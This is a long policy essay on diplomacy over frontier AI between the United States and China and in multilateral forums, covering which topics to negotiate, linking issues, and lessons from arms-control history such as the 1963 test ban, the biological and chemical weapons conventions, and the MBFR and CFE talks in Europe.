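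The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement because a binding treaty remains possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations at the General Assembly a month earlier. On the ladder of results, the talks are still at regular contact after more than twelve years.

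The United States was also reluctant. It had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, and Løvold blames it, along with Russia, for weakening the text. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of The Guardian's reporting, thought that the Americans, unlike the Russians, were looking for a compromise. China said it was open to a new protocol, but it risked little by saying so when another country was certain to block one, so its real position remains untested. Reports also conflict on where France and Germany stood. IBTimes UK lists them among the countries that wanted binding rules, while Antena 3 lists them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

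Consensus can work. In 1995 the same forum banned lasers designed to blind people, and the major powers gave up little by agreeing because no army had yet come to depend on them. Several of those powers are already building AI weapons, so they have more reason to veto limits on them.

### The AI summits

The summit series that began at Bletchley has no founding treaty or voting rules. Each host chooses whom to invite and writes the first draft, and governments then decide whether to sign.

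| Summit | Main text | Signatories | Position of the main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | The United States and China both signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | China attended but did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations | China signed; the United States and Britain declined |
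| Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | 88 countries and organisations | The United States and China both signed |

The number of signatories tripled in a little over two years, and the subject moved from the dangers of frontier AI towards access and economic benefits. The growth in numbers was probably not the main cause of this shift, although it looks like the loss of depth that the theory predicts. France and India chose broader agendas than Britain had, and the American government that came to Paris disliked regulation. By the end of that meeting, the powers were drifting apart and away from the summits' original purpose, according to *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025). Britain, which had founded the series, complained that the Paris text was too vague about governance and did not deal properly with national security.

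None of the four texts is binding. The most specific promises came from a smaller group at Seoul, where 16 companies, including one from China, agreed to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing a model. Later in 2024, nine countries and the EU, but not China, formed a network of government institutes that test AI systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that a network like this should one day be able to pause the development of a dangerous model. To do that, it would need Chinese members and probably a very different American government.

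### The UN Global Dialogue

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The co-chairs' summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, gives lower figures of more than 3,000 people and 163 countries. By either count, the Dialogue was far more inclusive than any of the summits. It covers only civilian AI and will meet again in New York in May 2027.

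The delegations disagreed about what they were there to discuss. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay based their statements on human rights, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! found little in the speeches about where governments might deal with threats to peace and security. The theme most likely to produce commitments was access to AI technology.

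Written submissions before the meeting showed a similar split. Governments were the only group whose first priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and manage AI themselves. Most other groups, such as companies and academics, put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). This matters to anyone who wants a universal forum to limit frontier AI, because most of the governments taking part would be there mainly for capacity-building.

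Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, admitted that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She didn't think countries should wait for it, and told reporters that groups of countries could act on child safety before any global framework existed (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

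### Two powers first, or a seat for everyone

In October 2023, Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison argued that negotiations should start with the United States and China. They wrote that these were the only two AI superpowers and that only they could keep the most dangerous uses in check. They wanted the two countries' leaders to talk privately first and bring in other countries later, perhaps through an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Two governments can also set up a warning channel faster because they don't need a hundred others to approve its wording. The Trump administration goes further and objects to any global governance of AI.

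Middle powers argue that they should take part because they would have to live with the results. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers must act together, because countries that aren't at the table end up on the menu. Some of them also have leverage, because a limit on computing power would be hard to check without their help. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need.

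Developing countries see AI above all as "a development issue", as the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, put it in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). They fear permanent dependence on foreign systems, some trained on their national data, and reject the idea that a few large economies should decide the rules. The UN's leaders add that the countries most exposed to the consequences of AI have had the least say. Taking part also costs money, and in April 2026 the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) asked for help with travel so that poorer members could attend.

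China has accepted bilateral talks while insisting on the United Nations as the main channel, and in 2025 its premier proposed a global AI cooperation organisation that might have its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China*. Xi gave the keynote address at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, which the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. Just Security interprets China's support for multilateralism partly as a response to American export controls, though that support could also be sincere.

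Whether to negotiate bilaterally or more widely depends on the subject. The United States and China can create an incident channel on their own without harming other countries, but they can't settle who gets access to AI by themselves. Chatham House warns that many developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology and care more about obtaining it than about regulating it, so they may not want strict limits even if they join the talks. If the two powers ever draft such limits, the nuclear precedent suggests showing the text to a committee of perhaps fifteen to twenty countries while it can still be changed. Countries with chip factories or large data centres would have the strongest claim to membership, along with a few that have neither and can speak for the rest.

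### Who should be in the delegation

Which ministry leads a delegation affects what it can offer. A science or commerce ministry may have technical knowledge that diplomats lack, but it can't make promises for the armed forces. Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the present dialogue, have the advantage of their presidents' confidence and a working channel. But they also handle trade, so a quarrel over tariffs or minerals could delay a warning system. Neither can set rules for how commanders supervise drones, so any agreement on military AI will need defence officials.

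The Iran nuclear talks are a good model for combining authority with technical knowledge. By early 2015 the foreign ministers were stuck on technical questions, such as how many centrifuges Iran could run. Iran sent the head of its atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, and the United States responded by sending its energy secretary, Ernest Moniz. Salehi had a doctorate in nuclear engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Moniz had taught physics. Each could judge a technical proposal and was senior enough to take it to his leader. The governments announced the outline of a deal about six weeks after the two men joined, though it built on more than a year of work by the foreign ministers.

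Few people in AI have both technical expertise and access to the president, so most delegations will need a political leader with that access and a technical deputy whom the leader listens to. The deputy should have a counterpart on the other side. If the two sides had exchanged names and job titles a few weeks before the 2024 Geneva talks, they would have seen the mismatch between their delegations.

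### What role companies should have

Governments can't prepare these talks without the companies. Private developers make most of the important decisions about frontier AI, and regulators depend largely on what developers choose to report, as Chatham House explains. Britain first gave its AI safety institute £100 million for two years, which is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. An incident channel also depends on companies' reports, because governments can't pass on warnings they haven't received, as OpenAI's delay over the Australian break-in showed.

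Companies also have reasons to slant the facts. Inspections and limits would cost them money, and admitting a weakness may help a competitor. A firm that is ahead might support rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In July 2026, the UN gave executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE seats alongside heads of state on a new commission. Critics quoted by Stokel-Walker objected that it had no members from civil society or universities. The commission's job is to spread access to AI, so the companies' influence there may do limited harm, but it would matter much more in a body that set safety limits.

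The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 suggests a better arrangement. Chemical companies had no vote, but they advised governments during the negotiations and let officials rehearse inspections at working plants. This helped negotiators design checks that could find a weapons programme without revealing commercial secrets.

Engineers from AI companies could explain to both delegations what a proposed test would measure and what it would reveal, then leave before the bargaining starts. Government testers should check the companies' important claims, and each delegation should hear from more than one company, because competitors are often quick to notice what a rival has left out.

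## Narrowing the agenda

Frontier AI affects weapons, trade, jobs and censorship, and governments that took up all of these in one dialogue would probably settle none of them. But a short agenda may leave out the most dangerous subjects, because they tend to be the hardest to agree on.

### Four tests for a topic

Early talks are most likely to succeed on subjects where both governments would gain from progress. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for such subjects in 44 American and Chinese documents, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak, and found at least moderate overlap on every major type of risk except privacy. For example, documents from both countries include calls for developers to tell users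 more about their AI systems.

This is a reasonable first filter, but two governments can use similar words for different aims. Kimmel notes that when Xi called in July for "secure and controllable" AI, he could have meant protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners. The American documents also include Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Even real agreement may not justify a meeting, because each government can make its own AI systems more reliable without the other's help. Kimmel suggests asking experts which safety efforts will be less successful unless the other country's government takes part.

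The second test is how much each side would have to reveal. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, say that joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let someone plant a backdoor in shared software. They think research on verification and on shared protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation. They are more wary of joint tests for whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons, since those tests draw on sensitive knowledge about the weapons.

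Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Experts should also be able to treat the topic as a technical problem. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of" helping its companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A rule requiring a government to pass on news of an escaped AI agent within three days would be easier to apply, because it depends on dates rather than motives.

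The last test is importance. A joint project on AI for weather forecasting might pass the other three tests but do nothing to reduce frontier AI risk.

The table applies these tests to six possible topics. The entries are rough judgements, and officials with access to secret information might change several of them.

| Topic | Would both gain? | What would each reveal? | Can experts work on it? | Importance |
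|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI incidents | Yes | That something has gone wrong | Yes | High in a crisis |
| Methods of testing for biological misuse | Yes | Little, if they leave out the biology | Yes | High |
| Using AI to repair open-source software | Yes | Flaws that their own spies might want to use | Yes | Fairly high |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Yes | Little, unless they discuss how command systems work | Partly | High |
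| Export controls on chips | Probably not | Little | No, the dispute is political | High |
| Limits on training frontier models | Only if both fear the race enough | Where their chips are and what they are doing | Partly | Very high |

A high score for importance can't make up for a lack of common interest. A government that expects to lose from any agreement on a topic will refuse unless it gets something else in return.

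### Issue linkage

Issue linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on concessions on another. It can create a bargain or wreck one. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each government would gain or lose compared with no agreement.

| Proposal | First government | Second government |
|---|---|---|
| The second lets outsiders test its laboratories' models | +6 | −2 |
| The first shares its tools for defending computer networks | −3 | +5 |
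| Both of the above | +3 | +3 |
| Each warns the other about AI incidents | +2 | +2 |
| The first eases its controls on chip exports | −8 | +6 |
| Incident warnings and easier chip exports | −6 | +8 |

If the two proposals were considered separately, one government would reject outside testing and the other would reject sharing the tools. Together, the proposals leave each government better off by 3. The formula that Kissinger and Dobrynin negotiated in secret in 1971 similarly combined the limits on missile defences that the Soviet Union wanted with the limits on offensive missiles that the United States wanted.

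Incident warnings need no linkage, since both governments gain from them. But if the second government refuses to set them up until the first eases its chip controls, the first faces a loss of 6 and will say no. Both then go without a warning system they wanted. Negotiators call this holding a topic hostage.

The second government would also lose something by carrying out the threat, so the threat is most believable when that government cares less about the warnings than the first does. A topic that both governments value about equally is therefore harder to use as leverage. Political crises can also halt talks on other topics, even without a deliberate threat. Kimmel recalls that China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, though the talks had little to do with the visit.

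Linkage also depends on trust. If the first government thinks there is only an even chance that the second will allow the tests, that promise is worth 3 to it instead of 6, and it gains nothing from the combined deal. The problem is worse when one side delivers something it can't take back, such as a shipment of chips, in exchange for a promise.

### The 1963 test ban

The Soviet Union first proposed a ban on nuclear tests in May 1955, as part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed every foreign military base. The United States was sure to refuse because it had commitments to defend Western Europe. President Eisenhower endorsed a test ban in 1957, but only together with international inspections and a halt to making nuclear material for weapons, which the Soviet government was sure to reject. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes the Soviet proposal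 as an attempt to score propaganda points. The broad agenda let both governments support a ban without risking its adoption.

Starting in 1959, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gradually agreed to separate the nuclear test ban from general nuclear disarmament, according to ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections. This left them with a dispute over inspections, which the Americans wanted because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake.

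In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States suggested 20, according to a chronology in TIME. The Soviet government withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send spies. In December 1962, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, it made a new offer of two or three. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its request to seven.

The two sides may have been even closer than that. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections if the Soviet Union agreed on how they would work. But Khrushchev hated the idea of foreign inspectors, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. When the final talks opened in Moscow in July, he refused to allow even one inspection, so no number could have satisfied both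 governments.

The solution was to exclude underground tests and ban only those in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which outsiders could detect without entering the country. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for on-site inspections. Khrushchev accepted the idea on July 2, and the negotiators met on July 15 and agreed on a text by July 25.

The negotiators also kept other subjects from delaying the treaty. The Soviet side wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, repeatedly called the pact important before he agreed that the test ban would not depend on it. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, likewise put less emphasis on the spread of nuclear weapons when the Soviet side showed no interest. The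 two sides did trade concessions within the treaty. The United States gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in exchange the Soviet Union accepted a clause allowing countries to withdraw.

Dropping underground tests removed the main obstacle, but it produced a treaty in ten days only once both governments wanted an agreement. The United States had raised similar limited bans in 1959, 1961 and 1962. In September 1961 the Soviet government, which had just resumed testing, rejected one and insisted on a comprehensive ban. Less than two years later it accepted much the same idea. By then the missile crisis had frightened both governments, and the Soviet Union's quarrel with China had grown worse. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China.

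The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout. Burr and Montford cite a tentative official estimate that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have killed more than 11,000 Americans. But the treaty hardly slowed the development of nuclear weapons. Kennedy had won the support of the American military chiefs by promising a vigorous programme of underground testing. The United States later carried out roughly 700 more tests and the Soviet Union nearly 500.

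Kimball and Boese add that the treaty weakened public pressure for a full ban, because it ended the tests that people could see and feared most. The limited treaty did not replace a full ban in the summer of 1963, since none was available then, but it may well have delayed a later one.

### Separating biological from chemical weapons

In the 1960s, governments usually discussed chemical and biological weapons together, as the 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned the use of both in war. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. Armies had used chemical weapons and kept large stocks to deter others from using them. Most armies had less faith in biological weapons, which acted slowly and could infect their own troops.

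President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Soviet government at first insisted on banning biological and chemical weapons together, and other critics feared that a separate biological treaty would reduce the pressure on governments to deal with chemical weapons. The Soviet government changed its position in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature a year later.

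The convention had no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that Russian president Boris Yeltsin later admitted the violation. Governments tried in the 1990s to add verification to the convention, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was not signed until 1993, but it required regular inspections of declared sites and gave members the right to demand inspections elsewhere. Its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023. The separate biological treaty probably did not cause the delay, since the Soviet government resisted intrusive inspections until 1987.

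The biological treaty was easy to agree on partly because governments thought they were giving up little, which made them less insistent on checks. The 2024 US–China statement on nuclear weapons has a similar weakness. Neither government seems to want AI to decide on a nuclear launch, so neither gives up much by promising not to allow it. If one of them changed its mind, the other would have no agreed way to find out.

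### What former negotiators think is feasible

In Kimmel's poll, the seven former US officials and the six people from AI safety or Track II work gave each of the twelve topics two scores from 1 to 5, one for feasibility and one for value in reducing serious risks. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress.

The former officials rated only nuclear risk and repairing open-source software above 50 per cent for feasibility. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help with the software, but that repairing it would require close cooperation.

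The ranking changed when Kimmel combined feasibility with value. The leading topics were then:

- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on AI models
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists
- nuclear risk

Kimmel recommends starting with the first three topics, since experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly align. But a topic can get a high combined score despite low feasibility if its value is high enough, and the former officials thought progress on each of these three was less likely than not.

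With so few people, one changed score could move a topic past the middle of the scale. If one of the seven former officials raised a score from 2 to 4, the group's average would rise by almost 0.3. Neither group is a random sample, since Kimmel relied on personal contacts and referrals, and the official negotiators were all American. A similar panel of former Chinese officials might rate open-source software or export controls quite differently.

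Other experienced people disagree about the best topic. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler call military AI the "most tractable issue". They argue that the U.S. and Chinese governments both want to avoid accidental escalation, whereas distrust over COVID-19 and China's surveillance of dissidents makes misuse harder to discuss. They want officials to work out, for example, what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with the other's vessel.

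Their case is strong for accidents of that kind, since both countries' forces operate close together. It is weaker for putting all of military AI on the agenda, because discussing targeting could expose how each side plans to fight. Biologists and model testers can also work on misuse while officers deal with drone collisions, so neither topic has to wait for the other.

### Talking without bargaining

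Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, want the US and Chinese governments to exchange technical methods rather than bargain. Their short agenda covers cyberattacks, AI help with weapons, and unreliable AI that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests for these dangers and reduces them, but neither would make its own precautions depend on the other's. The agenda would leave out export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to restrict open-source AI.

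Talks limited to exchanging methods are harder to use as leverage, because neither side is waiting for a concession. China could still cancel a meeting in protest, but it would lose useful information. But exchanging methods can't do much about a race. If each government would delay a dangerous model only if the other did too, they need a joint commitment, which the Brookings proposal rules out for now.

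*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, welcomes talks but advises the United States to sign nothing. As warnings, it cites Japan, which left the naval arms limits while its former partners' fleets still reflected them, and the Soviet Union, which cheated on the biological weapons treaty without being caught. R Street argues that AI is even harder to limit, because it has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage and it is hard to tell a research programme that complies with an agreement from one that doesn't.

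These are good arguments against limits that nobody can check, but they are less convincing against limits in general, since the chemical treaty, unlike the biological one, had inspections. R Street also praises the Cold War hotline as communication without arms control, but the American and Soviet governments set it up in a signed agreement in June 1963. If R Street's advice ruled out an agreement on running an incident channel, it would also rule out something much like the hotline it recommends.

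Singer takes a position between these two. He wants the governments to begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks, which he compares to crash-testing cars. They could discuss how to organise a "red team", a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or any specialist biology they give a model. This seems a good way to address the danger that Bucknall and colleagues identify, though an expert may find it hard to explain why a test works without giving away some of its content.

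### The dispute over chips

Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep export controls out of the talks, but the Chinese government has often wanted them included. At Geneva in 2024, its officials protested against American "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). China's view is easy to understand, because from Beijing the United States appears to be asking for help with the dangers of AI while trying to stop Chinese companies from building it.

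Singer rejects "chips for safety" and thinks a grand bargain on AI is neither realistic nor desirable. The trade has the trust problem described earlier, since China would keep the chips even if it later abandoned its safety measures. Smaller instalments could reduce that risk. For example, the United States might license a limited number of chips for a year and renew the licence only if Chinese laboratories had run the agreed tests. But the United States would need a way to confirm the tests and a president willing to defend the sales at home.

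Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks, where the governments already discuss them. This has become harder because the AI dialogue now takes place within the trade consultations, and a separate agenda helps less when the same officials handle both subjects. On November 16, 2026, the United States announced rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips abroad. The next day, the Chinese commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute could affect the AI talks.

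The United States and China may agree on one part of export policy. Gulf News reports that China has proposed its own export controls on AI tools capable of hacking. The United States restricts access to its most capable models for similar reasons. Officials could therefore compare how they keep such models away from criminals, and leave chips for another meeting.

### Limits on development itself

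Some people think the talks should directly address the development of more powerful AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty to delay AI that is much better than humans at every mental task. They believe such AI could cause human extinction if developers build it before learning how to control it.

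The draft treaty would forbid using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model, and training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would prohibit training a similar model in the same way. It would also restrict some research and ban clusters of more than 16 advanced chips outside monitored sites. A council led by the United States and China would run the treaty, and the two countries would try to get the rest of the world to join.

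Counting computing operations partly answers R Street's complaint that AI has no equivalent of tonnage for a treaty to limit. Scher and colleagues concede that better methods let developers get more capable models from the same number of operations, so they want to restrict research too. They also admit that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist, and that the United States would give up its lead.

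The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out a related proposal called Plan A in *AI 2040*. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that each government would audit sites containing at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips, so that neither could easily train a dangerous model in secret.

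Some readers of Plan A think it does too little to stop researchers from spreading more efficient methods, which might eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say to one another would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Kimmel worries instead that the plan asks for too much. China may see it as a disguised attempt to contain its rise, and with nuclear weapons it seems to prefer building up to parity rather than negotiating from a weaker position.

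According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that this would slow China as well, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. American negotiators could also point to rules already in place. But if China didn't follow, the United States would have given up part of its lead and would have less to offer in exchange.

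A limit also needs a foreseeable end, or governments may refuse to sign. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reviews earlier treaties and finds that they mostly set out how a member may leave, not how to tell whether the treaty has achieved its purpose. It proposes a five-year limit on training, during which a new organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing the limit that members would have to approve. If the members couldn't agree, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a large data centre.

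A fixed term might make a limit easier to accept, but it would also give companies a date to prepare for. They could stockpile chips and ideas and start racing again as soon as it expired.

All three proposals would bring chips back onto the agenda. Governments can't limit large training runs without knowing who has the hardware, and Scher and colleagues would use export controls to enforce their treaty. The United States can reasonably keep chips out of a meeting about test methods, but it could hardly do so in negotiations over how much computing power China may use.

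### Does a narrow agenda miss the main danger?

To someone who agrees with Scher and colleagues, talks about test methods look far too limited for the danger. Two governments could exchange excellent advice on keeping AI away from terrorists while their own laboratories built a system that nobody could control. The 1963 treaty gives this objection some support, because it addressed fallout but did not stop the arms race.

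The usual reply is that small agreements lead to larger ones. The record is mixed.

| First agreement | What it left out | What followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban, 1963 | Underground tests | Comprehensive ban, 1996, which has never entered into force | 33 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 21 years |
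| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | Any required cut in emissions | Montreal Protocol, 1987, which required cuts | 2 years |
| US–China pledge on commercial hacking, 2015 | Any means of enforcement | No stronger agreement | None so far |

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and a larger agreement that follows a smaller one may have other causes. The limited test ban came before treaties on outer space and the spread of nuclear weapons, but lingering fear from the Cuban missile crisis could explain all three. The ozone talks moved fast because scientists reported an ozone hole over Antarctica two months after the first agreement, and chemical companies expected to find substitutes.

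A delay of 21 or 33 years would probably be too long for AI. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median forecasts for when AI will automate its own research range from 2028 to 2033. If those forecasts are roughly right, small steps would have to lead to larger ones about as quickly as they did with ozone.

Still, the objection doesn't show that a broader agenda would do better now. Neither government appears willing to accept a limit on frontier development, and the Soviet government showed in 1961 that demanding a complete solution can be a convenient way to refuse a partial one. The narrow agenda would do harm if it used up the time of the few qualified officials or led the public to believe that governments had dealt with the danger.

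Organisers can reduce that risk by starting with work that a larger agreement would need anyway. Joint research on verification would help with almost any future limit, and shared test methods would help governments decide which models to restrict. Another general statement about human control would do less to prepare for later agreements, though it might be easier to announce. Track II groups could meanwhile draft possible limits, since they don't need either government's consent.

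The first agreement could also set a date for governments to return to the issues it leaves out. In the 1963 treaty, governments declared that they intended to end all nuclear tests, and in the biological treaty, members committed to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, but neither treaty set a deadline. An agreement on AI testing could require the two governments to meet again within a year to consider limits on training, which they might still refuse but would have to refuse openly.

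## Agreeing on terms and facts

Two governments can agree to discuss "AI incidents" and find out months later that one meant stolen models and the other meant systems that had stopped following instructions. Negotiators can prevent such misunderstandings more easily if they know whether they disagree about words, what to count, or the facts.

### Vocabulary, categories and facts

In the earlier example of inspecting large data centres, negotiators would need a common vocabulary, so that "data centre" and its Chinese translation refer to the same kind of building. They would also need to agree on categories, such as counting a data centre as large if it holds more than 10,000 advanced chips, and on facts, such as how many large data centres each country has. Disagreements over categories and facts are easy to confuse. If one government says its rival has 40 large data centres and the rival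 says 25, the rival may be lying, or the two may be using different cut-offs.

Negotiators should start with vocabulary, because neither side gives anything up by explaining its terms. The governments don't need a shared definition of every term. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary records both American and Chinese definitions, which is enough to warn an interpreter that a word could be misunderstood. *AI risk thresholds*, written by the European think tank CFG before the 2025 Paris summit, went further by proposing a working group to define terms such as "frontier AI", "deception" and "control" for all the countries attending. Such shared definitions would be useful for worldwide standards, but two governments setting up a warning channel could manage with perhaps a dozen.

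Governments can usually define categories during the talks, since where to draw a line is often what they are bargaining over, but they must settle the definitions before an agreement takes effect. Each government needs to know enough facts beforehand to estimate what it would give up under a deal. A full exchange of data can come later if the agreement provides a way to check the data.

### Sixteen years of counting soldiers

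The best-known talks to stall over a fact were between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, over troops in Central Europe. They opened in Vienna in 1973 and ended without agreement in 1989. Western governments called them Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR). The Soviet side objected to "balanced" because it suggested that the alliance with more soldiers should make bigger cuts. The delegates agreed on a longer title without the word, but hardly anyone used it.

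NATO wanted each alliance to reduce its ground troops in Central Europe to about 700,000. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) describes the dispute over how many the Warsaw Pact already had there. The Eastern delegations gave no figures until June 1976, when they declared 805,000. NATO's estimate was more than 150,000 higher. To reach the ceiling, the Pact would have had to withdraw 105,000 soldiers by its own count and more than 260,000 by NATO's.

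Neither side could safely accept the other's number. If the Pact withdrew 105,000 soldiers and NATO's estimate was right, at least 855,000 would remain, facing 700,000 on the Western side. If it withdrew 260,000 and its own figure was right, it would be left with 545,000.

Brady thinks different counting rules may explain the gap. NATO counted everyone in army uniform, while the East counted people who did the work of ground forces. A uniformed soldier assigned to a building project, for example, might appear in NATO's total but not the East's. NATO asked for figures on individual divisions to find out where the totals diverged. Eastern delegates suspected it of gathering intelligence, and NATO couldn't guarantee that more detail would solve the problem. When the two sides updated their figures in 1980, the gap was still about 150,000.

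By then the East had accepted NATO's principle of equal ceilings, on condition that NATO accept the Eastern data. That condition made the concession almost worthless to NATO. The Eastern delegations said that the talks didn't need agreed data and that NATO was using the issue to stall.

A lack of interest in a deal probably also prolonged the dispute. Brady says that the Nixon administration used the talks to resist pressure in Congress to bring American troops home, and that the East took part in exchange for a separate conference on European security. Freedman, in *Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions*, blames the stagnation on starting talks for political purposes with no clear basis for agreement. Jonathan Dean, who had led the American delegation, says in *MBFR past future* that NATO made the classic mistake of trying to solve its military problems by getting the other side to make larger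 cuts. Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, finds that leaders took little interest and that the proposals would have done little about the threat of a surprise attack.

### Why the next talks succeeded

New talks on conventional forces in Europe opened in March 1989. In November 1990, 22 countries signed the resulting treaty, known as CFE, which required them to cut more than 38,500 weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Treaty and the Mission*.

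The two alliances still disagreed about the size of their forces when the talks began. The Los Angeles Times article *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* reports that the Warsaw Pact had published its first detailed figures that January. NATO proposed to cut each side's tanks to 95 per cent of NATO's existing total. The table shows what this would have meant under each side's figures.

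| | NATO's figures | Warsaw Pact's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact tanks | 51,500 | 59,470 |
| NATO tanks | 16,424 | 30,690 |
| Proposed ceiling for each side | About 15,600 | About 29,200 |
| Tanks the Pact would remove | About 35,900 | About 30,300 |
| Tanks NATO would remove | About 800 | About 1,500 |

The Pact's figure for NATO's tanks was nearly twice NATO's own, partly because the Pact counted light tanks and NATO didn't. But the Pact now admitted that it had far more tanks than NATO, so by either side's figures it would remove more than 30,000. In the troop talks, the cut required of the Pact had been about two and a half times as large by NATO's figures as by the Pact's.

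Counting equipment also helped. A senior American official told the Los Angeles Times that equipment was easier to verify than troops. But the larger change was in Soviet policy. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations*, Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet negotiator, says Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the army and ease Western fears of it so that economic relations would improve. He recalls that the head of the Soviet armed forces "exploded" in the Politburo at some proposals, including on-site inspections, and that Gorbachev then stepped in to secure agreement.

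The order of events suggests that Soviet policy mattered more than definitions. The Soviet government accepted some on-site inspections in 1986 and announced troop cuts of its own in December 1988, and the Pact published its data only afterwards. Even with perfect counting rules in 1976, Soviet leaders would still have been unwilling to give up their advantage.

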